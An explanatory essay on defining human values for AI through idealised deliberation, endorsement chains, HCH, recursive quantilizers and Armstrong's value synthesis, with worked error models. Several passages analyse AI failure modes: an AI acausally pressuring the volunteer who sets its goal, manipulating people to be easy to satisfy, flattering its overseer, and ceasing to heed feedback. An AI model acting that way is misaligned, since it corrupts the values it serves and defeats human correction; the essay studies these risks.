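The definition first has to identify the brain. Researchers record a great deal about one volunteer, including scans of her brain, what she sees and hears, and how she responds. The definition then refers to the simplest program that accounts for the recordings, so nobody has to write that program down. One standard rule can make "simplest" exact by giving a program of L bits the weight 2^(−L), so a program ten bits shorter than another gets 1,024 times the weight. The hope is that, with rich enough recordings, the favoured program will respond to new situations as the volunteer would.

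Next, the definition puts this model in a simulated environment with a computer terminal. Because the environment exists only as a definition, its computer can be far more powerful than any real one, with a limit of, say, 2^(2^100) operations. A finite limit avoids the halting problem, provided the definition includes a default in case the volunteer doesn't finish within the limit.

Then the volunteer deliberates. She might save a copy of herself on the first morning so that she can later ask it whether she still seems sane. She can run other copies as critics, and she can design a better process of reflection and hand the deliberation over to it. Her deliberation is then an endorsement chain whose seed is the brain model and its environment. Christiano made the delegation explicit in a 2021 scheme. Eventually she, or whatever has replaced her, types a utility function into the terminal.

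She also has to know what kind of function to type, since U could score either whole worlds or the actions available to the AI. In *Indirect decision theory*, Christiano leaves open whether maximising the expected score of actions is a satisfactory alternative to maximising the expected score of worlds.

The AI outside can't run any of this, so it has to act while uncertain about U. Suppose it thinks there is a 70% chance that U gives a plan a score of 10 and a 30% chance that U gives it −50. The expected score is −8. If doing nothing scores zero, the AI should drop the plan, even though U probably gives it a positive score.

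*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* compares the definition to the number of primes below 2^(2^100). That number is definite, although nobody can count them all. We can still estimate it using a theorem, which shows that roughly one in 9 × 10^29 of the numbers below the limit is prime. No such theorem exists for centuries of human reflection, but some of its conclusions seem easy to guess, as does Fred's opinion of a solar system full of paperclips.

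### When the recordings pick out the wrong mind

A program that simply lists the recordings also reproduces them, and it is about as long as the recordings. The brain model can be shorter only if the recordings contain more information than it takes to write down the model, so a scan from one afternoon might not be enough.

More data doesn't rule out every rival. The shortest program might simulate a whole universe and then point to the place in it where the recordings occur. That universe might contain intelligent beings who work out that someone will use a program like theirs to define an AI's goal. They could reproduce every recording, then give their own answers once the simulated deliberation begins and there are no recordings to check them against.

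Testing the program on held-back recordings would expose a mere list, but not beings who are waiting for the deliberation to start. Limiting the program's computation would help more, since simulating a universe takes far more computation than simulating a brain. Researchers could also wait until they can build a working emulation of the volunteer and talk to it. This would be the most reassuring check, but they would lose the advantage of having a definition before that technology exists.

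*Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* objects that even a deliberate choice of model involves hidden moral choices. One is whether to include hunger. The author is less charitable and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave it out, but hunger may also be part of what lets people sympathise with those who suffer. Another is how long the deliberation should last, and the author doubts that anyone has useful intuitions about that.

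Christiano's approach handles length fairly well, because the volunteer can decide when she has finished if the limit is generous enough. She can also ask for changes to her environment. The absence of hunger is harder to correct this way. If it weakens her sympathy, she may see no reason to ask for hunger back, because she needed that sympathy to notice the problem.

### Acting on a definition nobody can compute

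An AI might understand the definition perfectly and still be unable to tell what follows from it. In an online exchange with Christiano, one critic argued that our intuitions about mathematical statements come from statements with short proofs or refutations. A statement about the result of an enormous deliberation probably has neither, so an AI's estimates of U could be very poor.

Christiano replied that a person could still try her best to maximise the output of such a deliberation, and that this seemed good enough. The AI would need to be very effective only at shorter-term tasks that are useful for many goals, such as gathering resources. This is a reasonable answer to the claim that nobody can pursue such an abstract goal at all. Someone who promises to do what her late grandmother would have wanted is in a similar position, and can often keep the promise.

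Developers usually train AI systems by scoring their behaviour, but nobody can look up U to assign a score. Christiano conceded that a symbolic definition of this kind isn't suitable for training. A system that already pursues written goals could use the definition as its goal, but developers would still need a way to build that system.

### Alone in the simulation

Yudkowsky's padded cell fairly describes Christiano's environment on the first day. A comment on *25 min talk on metaethical ai with questions from stuart* suggests that people's "fundamental norms" leave their actual moral views very under-determined, and that their surroundings and status games strongly influence those views. A volunteer who no longer has neighbours to impress or offend might become more honest with herself, or she might equally lose the habits that kept her decent.

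A sensible volunteer would use the computer early on to create company. Copies of herself are a poor substitute for other people because they share her blind spots. If she has data on other people and can simulate them, she gets real disagreement, but she also gets complete power over everyone who disagrees with her, including the ability to restart a critic who annoys her. The designer could avoid the worst of this by beginning with several people and denying any one of them control over the rest, but would then have to choose rules for the group.

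A shorter deliberation would be more familiar, and the saved copy from the first morning could check the result. That copy would guard well against obvious madness, but it would also reject some real moral progress as madness, especially at what Yudkowsky calls a long distance.

### An AI that influences its own goal

The researcher Wei Dai objected that the AI might affect what the volunteer types without ever communicating with her. Philosophers call this influence *acausal*. It can arise because the volunteer has a computer powerful enough to predict the AI, and the AI can reason about her predictions.

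Suppose the volunteer is choosing between a demanding utility function and one that gives the maximum score whatever happens, and she predicts how the AI would behave under each. If the AI can tell that she would choose the easy function whenever she predicted trouble under the demanding one, it has a reason to be the sort of AI that causes trouble. Its goal would then partly reflect what is easy to satisfy. Dai thought this counted strongly against indirect normativity, whatever kind of object the volunteer outputs.

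One reply was that the AI can't control a volunteer who doesn't listen to it. Her environment should take no input from outside, and she should not run the AI or any other dangerous program on her computer. She would write her definition without knowing which AI will receive it.

This closes the loop, but it also prevents her from checking what an AI would do with her definition. Dai suggested that the people inside might treat the rule as a precaution and relax it once they understood enough to model the AI safely. Another commenter argued more broadly that people inside the deliberation can notice any problem that outsiders have noticed, and can refuse to bargain until they are ready.

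These replies work if the volunteer becomes careful before she becomes powerful. The designer can help by giving her an ordinary computer at first and increasing its speed slowly, since predicting an advanced AI in detail takes a lot of computation. Telling her about Dai's objection before she starts would also help.

### Many ways to idealise a person

Suppose two teams solve all these problems and build definitions from the same volunteer. One gives her a library first and company later, the other does the reverse, and she ends up with different values in the two cases. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what could make either result the right one.

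If a robot's program has a slot containing the goal "maximise paperclips", we can make the robot cleverer and check that the slot hasn't changed. Humans have a tangle of desires, habits and principles instead of such a slot, and the idealisation has to turn that tangle into definite values. If its output defines the volunteer's true values, a designer can't require it to preserve them. *a test for those who propose to “extract” or “extrapolate” our preferences* similarly argues that a physical description of the world contains no preferences, and that extrapolating them presupposes a system of values.

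Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. It shows him its ideal world, in which light bounces between tiny mirrors and computes something he has no concept for. It tells him creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a ridiculously severe mistake. He would agree if he went through the process that produced this being, but knowing that doesn't help him decide whether the process would make him wiser or turn him into an alien.

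The same difficulty arises with an ordinary book. Suppose a novel contains no falsehoods or logical errors, but regularly turns altruists into egoists. Should the volunteer's library include it? If it changed her, she would say that it had opened her eyes, while her friends might say that it had brainwashed her. Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an entry in an online reference work, allows a person to consider more arguments only if they aren't "hacking my brain", which requires a definition of hacking. One possible test counts an influence as hacking if it would have worked whatever its content. A speaker who could persuade you of anything would count. But so would growing up in a town you love, since you would probably have loved a different town if you had grown up there, and the novel would not count because it persuades through its content.

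Carlsmith looks for a way to pick out one correct idealisation. Giving the volunteer all the facts seems the most neutral, but the facts don't determine how she should settle a conflict between two things she wants for their own sake, or how much a simple principle should count against a strong intuition. We could use her present attitudes to decide how she should reflect, but she may be undecided about that too, and if those attitudes are final, she can never be mistaken about how to reflect. Letting her idealised self decide is circular, and a brainwashed volunteer would probably approve of the method that brainwashed her.

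Adding more checks only postpones the problem. Carlsmith wonders why, if ten copies of him think for a thousand years, there shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years. *Arguments for moral indefinability* describes a possible moral theory in which an imprecise claim is acceptable but no precise version of it is. "She should think for long enough" may be such a claim, but a formal definition has to state the length of time as a number.

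A defender can reply that an AI only needs a process that people would sensibly prefer to their own present judgment, not the one correct idealisation. Carlsmith says his argument about endless checking isn't aimed at this more modest goal. He also thinks many idealisations would agree about some things, since few versions of him would want to spend the world's resources on eating bricks. A designer could therefore run the definition from several seeds and let the AI act where nearly all the results agree. This would rule out many disasters, though the designer would still have to decide which seeds to include.

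An endorsement chain also avoids making present attitudes final. The volunteer chooses the first successor using their present attitudes, which later versions can overrule. But this is one of many ways to mix actual and idealised attitudes, and Carlsmith's question of why anyone should prefer it still applies. He thinks people partly have to create their values by choosing, and that no hypothetical version of a person can bind the actual one. If he is right, whoever designs the seed makes some of those choices for other people.

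A reader of Carlsmith's essay argued that only people whose values are still unsettled lose nothing by deferring to a seed. For them, any reasonable seed will lead to the answer if all such seeds converge, and if they don't, no result is better than another. But someone who is already sure that she wants to help others would lose something she cares about if an arbitrary process changed her mind. She could choose a conservative seed that fills the gaps in her views and protects her firm convictions. This is sensible if her convictions are good, but a confident slave owner in 1700 could have used the same seed to protect his.

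## Choosing the question each version answers

After choosing a seed, a designer has to decide what to ask it. "Which procedure should replace you?" is hard to answer well, because the seed has to compare whole ways of thinking, including some it has never tried. Four proposals substitute easier questions, and they differ in how much each version has to understand to answer.

| Design | What each version has to answer |
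|---|---|
| Short delegation | How good are these next 24 hours, and who should judge after me? |
| Help from copies | What is the answer to this question, if copies of me can help? |
| Feedback at every level | Which judges are good, and what makes a judge good at assessing other judges? |
| A single calculation | Nothing: an AI estimates which values a person holds and how far each one supports or rejects the others |

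### One day at a time

In 2021, Christiano and colleagues at the Alignment Research Center described a chain of very short judgments. They were working on *eliciting latent knowledge*, the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows when nobody can check its answers. Even if they solved this for questions that people understand and that have clear answers, such as whether Ruth will have dinner tomorrow, they still couldn't ask the AI how good a plan is in the long run. The answer might depend on ideas that humans don't have yet, for example about what would make an alien form of life matter morally.

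In this scheme, a person judges only the next 24 hours. The AI considers many actions, each leading to a different possible world, and most of these worlds contain people she could hand over to. Ruth might compare herself tomorrow if the AI locks the front door tonight with herself tomorrow if it doesn't. She questions the AI about both, learns that one of them missed a meal, and picks the other. By default, she picks a near-future version of herself, because she trusts people very similar to her. She could also pick somebody else, perhaps because she is about to die or thinks the other person is wiser.

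Call her choice H(1). The AI predicts whom H(1) would pick from the same set of worlds, then whom that person would pick, and so on for a long time. Finally, it predicts how much the last delegate would like each action that it could take today, and takes her favourite. Ruth never has to judge the distant future herself. She relies on delegates who have had many more days to develop the ideas she lacks. (If chance plays a part, each delegate picks a probability distribution over people, and somebody has to decide how to combine the views of people who disagree.)

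As with Christiano's 2012 definition, the AI can gather generally useful resources without knowing the final verdict. In this scheme, it must also keep people safe until they can give it instructions. An AI that seeks power for itself has a similar planning problem, since it gathers resources for its future copies to use. The scheme assumes that keeping people safe takes fairly few resources, even when competing with such an AI, and that the world can wait while people think.

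Christiano and his colleagues accept that small errors at each step could take the chain badly off course. They reply that ordinary life carries the same risk, because people's choices today affect who they will be tomorrow, and that people can be just as cautious inside the scheme as outside it. This is a fair reply about slow, accidental drift. But unlike ordinary life, the scheme involves searching thousands of possible tomorrows for the one that most appeals to a person today, and that search can find tomorrows that appeal for bad reasons.

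Judging one day at a time also hides some kinds of manipulation. Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world shows Ruth a ten-second advert, and five years later she devotes her life to making them, though no single day looked wrong. The proposed remedy is to consider all the adverts she could have seen. She had no strong preference among them beforehand, and nearly all the versions of her who saw a different one think a world of paperclips is bad. The AI can therefore discount the version who wants paperclips, without understanding how the advert worked.

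Averaging fails if good judgment depends on conditions that are rare among the possible ones. Suppose people slowly lose their minds in any atmosphere slightly different from the normal one. Most of the atmospheres an AI could imagine would then produce mad delegates, and the average would mostly reflect their conclusions. The proposed remedy is to make an exception for conditions close to those humans have adapted to. This seems sensible for air, but it is harder to apply to a new technology or a new kind of society, where nobody knows which differences matter.

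### Delegates with lives of their own

Wei Dai asked Christiano how this scheme improved on his 2012 definition, which relied on a simulated volunteer. Christiano answered that an AI might be able to acquire power without being able to reason about a definition that abstract, and that people in conditions as unfamiliar as the volunteer's might reach bad conclusions. The new scheme relies on people who live in the real world under their AI's protection. Ideally, none of them could tell that the AI was only imagining them.

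Dai pointed out that the chain could reach worlds the AI considers very improbable. If each delegate's favourite had a one-in-ten chance of existing given the previous choice, the ninth would live in a world with a probability of one in a billion. An AI that wants influence has to predict likely futures, and it may be bad at predicting strange ones. Christiano said he was imagining delegates very similar to the people who will actually exist, partly because he is scared of relying on very alien ones. But because the delegates do the choosing, a designer who wants to guarantee this similarity has to restrict their options, and no delegate could then lift the restriction if it excluded the wisest candidates.

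Dai also asked how anyone would get an opinion from the last delegate, who is busy with her own life. The AI could copy her into a virtual environment and explain the original person's situation, but the copy would then know that she wasn't in the real world. Christiano would prefer to ask each delegate only what she wants from her own future. Suppose the AI imagines a future in which, thirty years from now, a delegate asks her AI to build a hospital and it can't, because it gathered no resources in the first decade. Earlier delegates didn't notice the problem because they were safe and well fed. Her disappointment counts against that future, so the AI chooses a different action today. She doesn't have to compare her world with another one, or know that her answer could prevent her own world from existing.

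Christiano doubts that the strong form of this can work, because delegates may become wiser and realise that something in their past was bad. Suppose one of them has a daughter who would never have been born if the AI had behaved better thirty years earlier. If she admits that it behaved badly, the AI will choose a history without her daughter, so she has a strong reason to say that she is content. If every delegate protects her own history, the AI has no incentive to gather resources early, because nobody will rate it lower for failing to.

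A delegate might also want to send the decision back to an earlier point. If she has no food for the night, she may wish the AI had acted differently last week more than she wants any tomorrow it can offer now. The scheme would use complaints like this because they show the AI how to keep people safe. But an AI could also prevent complaints by making people easy to satisfy. To remove that incentive, the scheme would have people from one possible future judge a different one. Christiano worried that these judges would look for signs of which future was theirs and favour it. He saw no way to restore the AI's incentive to gather resources without giving up the separation between judges and the people they judge. He thinks many other ways of defining values have a worse version of this problem.

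### Asking for help

Someone who delegates loses control of what happens next. Two older proposals by Christiano use advice instead of delegation, so the person who asks keeps control.

Arbital's *Approval-directed bootstrapping* describes a 2014 idea in which an AI called Arthur takes the action that its human overseer, Hugh, would rate most highly. An action's rating is the one Hugh would give if Arthur asked him about it instead of taking it. Hugh can't judge every clever proposal unaided, so he may consult Arthur while he thinks. Arthur's advice is then another action for Hugh to rate, again with Arthur's help. This defines every rating in the endless series before Arthur does anything.

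In practice, Hugh rates a random sample of actions and Arthur learns to predict the ratings. Arthur isn't much help at first, but as he learns, the pair judge actions better and so train him better. The argument assumes that a weaker mind can oversee a slightly stronger one if it thinks for a long time. This is plausible for checking a proof, which Hugh can do line by line, but less plausible for noticing that Arthur has flattered him, because Hugh may enjoy the flattery just as much after thinking for an hour.

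Christiano later gave the general idea the name HCH, short for Humans Consulting HCH. A person has a machine that answers any question exactly as she would if somebody asked her, and the person whom it imitates has the same machine. If H(q, M) is her answer to the question q when she can consult the machine M, the definition is:

HCH(q) = H(q, HCH)

Suppose Ruth has an hour to decide about the loan. She asks the machine whether paying a gambler's creditor directly works better than giving him cash, and whether she could afford to lose the money. Each question goes to a copy of Ruth who also has an hour and can ask questions of her own. If each Ruth asks ten questions, and the questions go five levels down, 111,111 Ruths think for an hour each, which adds up to nearly thirteen years.

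The equation doesn't always have exactly one solution. If Ruth passes the original question to the machine and repeats its answer, every possible answer satisfies the equation, and if she always gives the opposite answer, none does. Limiting the number of levels solves this, because the copies at the bottom have to answer without the machine. But if Ruth always gives the opposite answer, her answer then depends on whether the number of levels is odd or even, as did the result of stopping the cycle between the friends and the strangers.

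### A tree of questions

An endorsement chain is a line of successors, whereas HCH is a tree in which every answer goes back to the person who asked. If a copy of Ruth in a chain decided that only survey scores matter, she could end the chain by handing over to the score-maximising program. In a tree, the Ruth who asked can ignore that copy, put the same question to another copy in different words, or ask a third copy to look for the mistake.

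But the Ruth at the top still has to decide which answers to believe, and her copies share her blind spots. The AI safety researcher Abram Demski objected, in the discussion of his essay *Learning Normativity* (2020), that if people noticed systematic flaws in how HCH reasons, they would have no systematic way to correct them.

One response is to advise the person in HCH. If somebody warns Ruth that she trusts confident people too easily, every copy of her gets the warning too. In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, a follow-up, Demski doubts that this is enough. To keep HCH safe, the person must avoid certain methods, such as simulating an unrestricted search through a huge set of hypotheses, and nobody has worked out the full list. A safe HCH also has to reason in steps that humans can follow, so it may be unable to use concepts that a less careful AI could discover and exploit. Christiano describes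 a similar trade-off, in which a more guarded person makes the system less capable but more likely to reflect her interests.

A designer could combine a tree with a line by asking HCH who should judge next. Attempts to build something like HCH also turn the tree into a line. In *iterated amplification*, a person works with many copies of a simple assistant, and developers train a faster assistant to imitate the whole team. The person then works with copies of the new assistant, and the process repeats. She takes part in every round, so she has regular chances to catch errors. But if training introduces a fault that she doesn't notice, the assistants on her next team will all have it.

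### Feedback on the judges

Demski's own proposal starts from how people learn a language. No rule book describes correct English completely, everybody makes mistakes when speaking, and native speakers sometimes misjudge whether a sentence is correct. Children still learn to tell correct usage from common errors. *Learning Normativity* argues that an AI should learn what people mean by "should" in the same way, using many kinds of evidence and treating none of them as final.

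Such a system must be able to learn even though any piece of feedback may be wrong. It should accept uncertain feedback and work out what people meant by it, since "weird" can mean unusual or bad, and a person's ratings may get worse just before lunch. People should also be able to criticise how the system reached an answer, because bad reasoning sometimes produces good answers, and the system should learn general lessons from the criticism. No part of the system should be exempt from criticism, because if a separate module used all the criticism to correct the rest, nobody could correct a fault in that module.

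Standards of success raise the same problem. Designers who can't write down the right values can build a system to learn them, but then they have to specify what counts as learning them well. They can have the system learn that too, and so on without end. Demski wants the system to learn at every level and to apply what it learns at one level to others, since nobody can give separate feedback on infinitely many levels.

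A commenter suggested that the system treat all feedback as a message from someone trying to communicate. It would try to infer what the person expected her words to convey, and could even interpret its own source code this way. Demski agreed that his model lacked this idea but didn't want to start from it, because a fixed theory of communication would be another part the system couldn't revise.

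### Recursive quantilizers

Demski builds his model from *quantilizers*, which pick good options without looking for the very best. A quantilizer starts with a *safe distribution*, a way of generating options at random that rarely produces a catastrophe. It ranks the options with a value function, then picks at random from the top fraction q. Always taking the top option would make it more likely to pick one that scores well because of a mistake in the value function.

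If the safe distribution produces a catastrophe with probability c, the quantilizer does so with probability at most c/q. In the worst case, all the catastrophic options are in the top fraction, so they make up c/q of it. If c is one in a million and q is one in ten, the risk is at most one in 100,000.

In the first version, each option is a package containing a value function, a safe distribution, a value for q and an answer to the user's question. The quantilizer takes its value function, safe distribution and q from three different packages and produces a new package. This process repeats until another round would leave the mixture of packages unchanged, and the user then takes an answer from that mixture. Many mixtures are stable, including crazy ones, so the result depends heavily on the starting mixture.

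Demski found a serious flaw. Malicious packages in the starting mixture could choose successors that look innocent but contain subtle faults, and then disappear. People who inspected the final mixture could no longer find the packages responsible, so feedback against them would have no effect. An endorsement chain can fail in the same way if a bad early version appoints a successor whose faults are hard to detect.

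In *Recursive Quantilizers II*, the options are now question-answering systems, and people supply the first safe distribution and value function. The first round applies their feedback literally. In each later round, the quantilizer gets a value function from one randomly drawn system and a safe distribution from another. The two draws come from separate branches of a tree, so no system evaluates itself.

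Demski's proposal is meant to let people always correct the system while leaving it free to reinterpret what they say. These aims conflict, because a system that can reinterpret anything can explain away every correction. The proposal resolves this by applying every correction literally in the first round, where it eliminates systems that misbehave. People can also eliminate systems that fail to penalise misbehaviour in others, and systems that fail to penalise *those* systems. In later rounds, the surviving systems can interpret the same feedback more intelligently. For an endorsement chain, this would mean improving the seed and restarting the chain whenever people have new feedback.

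A practical version would have to receive much of its feedback partway through training. By then, the system may be confident that people are wrong about something important, and it may stop using their feedback. Demski expects that developers would often restart training from scratch in the early stages.

### When the rounds add up

Demski admits that repetition undermines the main attraction of quantilizers. If each round's output becomes the safe distribution for the next, the limit on risk grows from c/q to c/q², then c/q³, and so on. If c is one in a million and q is one in ten, the limit reaches 1 after six rounds and no longer constrains the risk. Later rounds might get better enough at recognising catastrophes to keep the total risk small, but Demski has no argument that they would improve fast enough.

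A single bad value function, chosen at random, can also select a bad system, which then supplies an input to a later round. If either input is bad enough, the result will be bad too, and the process may not correct it.

Even the first round may be too dangerous. Suppose that one system in a billion fits people's feedback well, while one in a million is coherent and capable but has disastrous values. To find the good systems, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a billion. The upper limit on the probability of disaster, c/q, is then 1,000, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

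One possible repair, from a comment on the post, is to consider only systems close to the current one. "Close" is difficult to define here, because a system might give almost exactly the same answers as the current one but recommend a successor with the opposite values. Any measure of closeness would have to compare their successors as well, and the successors of those. Another suggestion is to stop unless the next system is better in every important respect and has, say, half the chance of causing a catastrophe. But an earlier system has to estimate that chance, and a single bad estimate could cause the catastrophe.

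Another commenter asked why a system should handle feedback at every level if people can give it at only a few. Demski replied that the system can generalise, since a lesson about manipulation at one level may apply at all of them. If people can't give feedback at the sixth level because they can't keep that many levels in mind, the system should consider what people with better memories would say, as long as we would trust such people to reason better. The commenter thought simpler training might already produce a system that interprets people carefully at all levels, and preferred methods that people can fix as they fail. Such methods are more practical for AI systems whose failures people can survive and recognise, but they don't provide the definition of values that an endorsement chain is meant to provide, one an AI could follow without further correction.

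### A single calculation

In *Resolving human values, completely and adequately* (2018), the AI researcher Stuart Armstrong uses no successors and instead proposes that an AI combine one person's conflicting values in a single calculation. He thinks elegant solutions tend to leave out much of what people care about, so he aims for an *adequate* one. Such a solution should avoid outcomes that are disastrous by the person's current values, and it should give a strong value a strong influence unless the person's other values conflict strongly with it.

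The AI starts with statements that the person might agree to, such as "I like eating bacon" and "I want to keep slim". It gives each statement v a weight w(v) from 0 to 100, according to how strongly she holds it. It also estimates how much v endorses or rejects each possible *reward*, which measures how well things are going in one respect. This endorsement, θ(v, R), ranges from −1 to 1. The reward R then enters the AI's goal with this strength:

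strength(R) = the sum of w(v) × θ(v, R) over all statements v, or 0 if the sum is negative

Armstrong sets the bacon reward at 1 for someone who always indulges and 0 for someone who never does, and the slimness reward the other way round. He gives no weights, so those below are invented. The scores for eating bacon in moderation, 0.7 for bacon and 0.8 for slimness, are also invented. The person's liking for bacon has weight 40 and her wish to be slim has weight 60.

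| Other statement she holds | Strength of bacon and slimness | Always eats bacon | In moderation | Never eats bacon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40 and 60 | 40 | 76 | 60 |
| "I'm not worried about my weight" (30) | 40 and 30 | 40 | 52 | 30 |
| "I'm not worried about my weight" (80) | 40 and 0 | 40 | 28 | 0 |
| "Short-term values are less important" (20) | 30 and 60 | 30 | 69 | 60 |

Moderation wins except in the third row, where the person cares so little about her weight that the sum for slimness is 60 − 80 = −20. The rule replaces this negative sum with zero because the AI would otherwise conclude that she wanted to be fat, when she only wanted to stop caring about her weight.

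In the last row, one statement rejects another. Armstrong has the AI put all the statements in some order and adjust their weights one at a time. Only endorsements from earlier statements affect a statement's weight, in proportion to those statements' adjusted weights, and no weight can fall below zero. The AI averages the results over every possible order. In half the orders, the statement about short-term values comes before the liking for bacon and reduces its weight from 40 to 20. In the other half, it comes after and the weight stays at 40, so the average is 30.

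Armstrong's method always gives an answer, even when values reject each other. Suppose Ruth trusts her friends' judgment and strangers' judgment with weight 50 each, and each of these attitudes fully rejects the other. If the AI kept updating both at once, their weights would alternate between 50 and 0 forever. With Armstrong's method, whichever attitude comes first keeps its 50 and the other falls to 0, so each gets 25 when averaged over the two orders.

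Averaging over orders also protects values from mistakes. A statement comes before any one opponent in half the orders, so even a very strong opponent can remove at most half of the statement's weight. A mistaken belief that only survey scores matter therefore couldn't completely erase a person's concern for friendship by rejecting that concern. But bad values get the same protection, so Fred's conviction that hatred is never a reason to kill could remove at most half the weight of his hatred of Steve. To remove the killing from the AI's goal altogether, the conviction might have to directly reject the reward for the killing. A mistaken belief about survey scores could also directly reject the reward for friendship.

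### Values the person hasn't formed

The AI also has to handle questions that the person has never considered. Armstrong's example is liposuction, which would let her eat bacon and still be slim. She will oppose it if somebody introduces it with "lazy people can cheat by", but not if they begin with "efficient people can optimise by". Armstrong averages the weight her opposition would have across futures in which she thinks about the matter and her values develop naturally, without undue influence from the AI. He says that the exact choice of these futures is vitally important and still needs work. This choice brings back most of the difficulty of choosing a seed, because somebody has to decide which ways of changing her mind are natural.

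The average may also match no version of her. Suppose her opposition will end up at either 0 or 10, with equal probability. The AI uses 5, which will be wrong either way. If she also wants her values to agree with the AI's calculation, the AI has a reason to manipulate her until they do.

Armstrong also lets a person's values endorse or reject different methods of calculation. The AI then adds up the goals that these methods produce, giving more weight to the methods the person favours. It still uses the original method to measure how much the person favours each one, so this is like a chain that stops after D(0) chooses D(1). Adding goals together also fails people with all-or-nothing values. Someone who believes that only total welfare matters may strongly prefer an AI that acts on this completely to one that acts on it 99.99%.

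According to *Some Comments on Stuart Armstrong's "Research Agenda v0.9"*, a later version of Armstrong's proposal sorts a person's preferences by level and combines them from the top down, updating the procedure after each level. Preferences about how to combine preferences can therefore affect everything below them. This version is closer to an endorsement chain, but lower-level preferences can't correct a mistake at the top.

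Some people will reject any values an AI attributes to them because they don't like being told what they want. Armstrong isn't sure that this matters. If someone would object equally to every result, the AI may as well ignore the objection, and if she would object more to some results than others, the AI can take the difference into account. But she might also have a good reason to object, such as a promise to her mother that the AI missed. The calculation can include how strongly she objects, but to have the promise itself considered, she would have to explain it to someone who could change the list of statements.

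## Calculating whether errors shrink or grow

If human values are by definition whatever an endorsement chain concludes, that conclusion can't be wrong. A program that maximises a survey score would be right to ignore friendship as soon as somebody handed the decision over to it. To ask whether mistakes grow along a chain, we need a standard of error other than the chain's conclusion.

### What counts as an error

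The strictest standard is a moral truth that holds whatever the chain concludes. If friendship matters even when it doesn't raise survey scores, the program is wrong, and so is every version that agrees with it. Only this standard allows the seed and all its successors to be wrong together. Researchers can't look up the truth to check a chain's answers, but they could test the chain on questions they already feel sure about, such as whether slavery is wrong, and hope it does equally well on the rest. They also have to assume that there is a truth to find, as Wei Dai openly does in *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022), an essay on whether mistaken values tend to correct themselves.

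We could instead compare the result with a noise-free run from the same seed. In that run, B, the person with a month and a library, has no bad nights and no unlucky order of books. If she would have chosen the critics in that run, choosing the program was an error. If her way of reading evidence leads her to the program every time, the program is correct by this standard, even if it is bad.

Researchers could measure this kind of error by running the chain repeatedly. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each run independently departs from the noise-free answer 10% of the time. Two runs then disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), so researchers can calculate the error rate from the disagreement rate. This assumes that the noise-free answer is the more common one, because runs that departed from it 90% of the time would also disagree 18% of the time. Somebody must also decide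 which influences are noise, which is easy for a bad night's sleep but hard for a friend's remark that changed B's mind.

The last standard is whether the seed would accept the result when shown it. The person with a day could read about a world run for survey scores and say whether it contains what she cares about. This test needs only a person, a description and a question, so researchers could apply it to any chain short enough to run. But her answer may depend on how the description is worded, and a seed from 1700 might reject a result in which slavery had been abolished.

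Later versions may disagree with the seed about the result, so somebody must decide whose judgment counts. A commenter on Dai's essay imagines a future in which people approved every step and ended up with electrodes in their brains giving them constant pleasure. He would defer to future people if they simply understood more than we do. To check, he would give the facts known to both groups to people slightly cleverer than either. He would not defer to people who had been damaged, which he would test by asking whether they could still survive as hunter-gatherers. The people with electrodes fail this test, but so does anyone who needs insulin, and needing insulin doesn't make someone's ethical opinions worse. Consulting cleverer people is more sensible, though it brings back Carlsmith's question of why one should stop at any particular level of cleverness.

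The three models below work with any of these standards and use invented numbers for illustration. Researchers have run experiments on real chains of people and language models, but nobody knows what the numbers would be for a chain that defines human values.

### An error that carries over

In the first model, the seed has an error of size 1. Each version passes on a fraction c of the error it inherited and adds 0.05 of its own:

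error(n+1) = c × error(n) + 0.05

| c | Error after 10 steps | After 50 steps | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 1.4 | 2.6 | 5 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 3.5 | Grows without limit |
| 1.1 | 3.4 | 176 | Grows without limit |

With c = 0.8, each version removes a fifth of the error it inherits and adds 0.05. The error settles at 0.25, because a fifth of 0.25 is 0.05. Over a long chain, the error would rise to 0.25 even if the seed had none.

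The row for 0.99 shows that a chain can end up worse than its seed even if every version corrects some of the error it inherits. Each version removes 1% of that error, which keeps the total bounded, but the chain still ends five times as far from the right answer as it began. The long-run error is 0.05/(1 − c), so this chain improves on its seed only if c is below 0.95.

When c is above 1, errors compound. This can happen if a mistake affects how a version looks for mistakes. For example, a version that slightly overestimates how hostile its critics are might choose a successor with fewer critics. That successor would be less likely to notice the overestimate and might remove more critics.

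### Losing a value and recovering it

The second model covers all-or-nothing errors, in which a version either has a particular value, such as concern for friendship, or lacks it. In the simplest case, the earlier example, each step has a 1% risk of losing the value and no later step restores it, so 63% of chains have lost it after 100 steps.

One way to do better is to make each step safer than the last. If the risk starts at 1% and halves every time, the total risk stays below 2% however long the chain runs, since 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 and so on never exceeds 2. But this is demanding, because the eleventh step must have a risk of only about one in 100,000, and the twenty-first about one in 100 million. We would need good reasons to believe such figures, and the versions that could provide them don't exist when the chain begins.

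Slower improvement would be enough for any chain that anyone is likely to run. If the risk of losing the value is 1% at the first step, half of 1% at the second, a third of 1% at the third and so on, an endless chain will eventually lose it. After a million steps, though, only about 13% of chains would have lost it.

The alternative is to let later versions repair the loss. Suppose a version without the value has a 4% chance of regaining it at each step, while a version with the value still has a 1% chance of losing it. Losses and recoveries balance when 20% of chains lack the value, because 1% of the other 80% equals 4% of the 20%.

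| Steps | Chains lacking the value if the seed had it | Chains lacking the value if the seed lacked it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 100% |
| 10 | 8% | 68% |
| 50 | 18% | 26% |
| 100 | 19.9% | 20.5% |

At every step, the gap between the two columns shrinks by 5%, the chance of loss plus the chance of recovery. After 100 steps, it makes almost no difference whether the seed cared about friendship.

Losing the seed's influence is a great benefit if the seed was a slave owner who lacked a concern he should have had, but it is much less welcome if the seed's values were good. To preserve that influence, a designer has to keep both rates close to zero, and then a chain whose seed lacks something important may never acquire it.

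Even if a good chain treated good and bad values differently, the seed's own list of values would not affect the long-run result. For example, the chain might lose a good value 1% of the time and recover it 4% of the time, with the rates reversed for a bad value. In the long run, it would then have each good value 80% of the time and each bad one 20% of the time. Those percentages would come entirely from the versions' tendencies to adopt some values and drop others.

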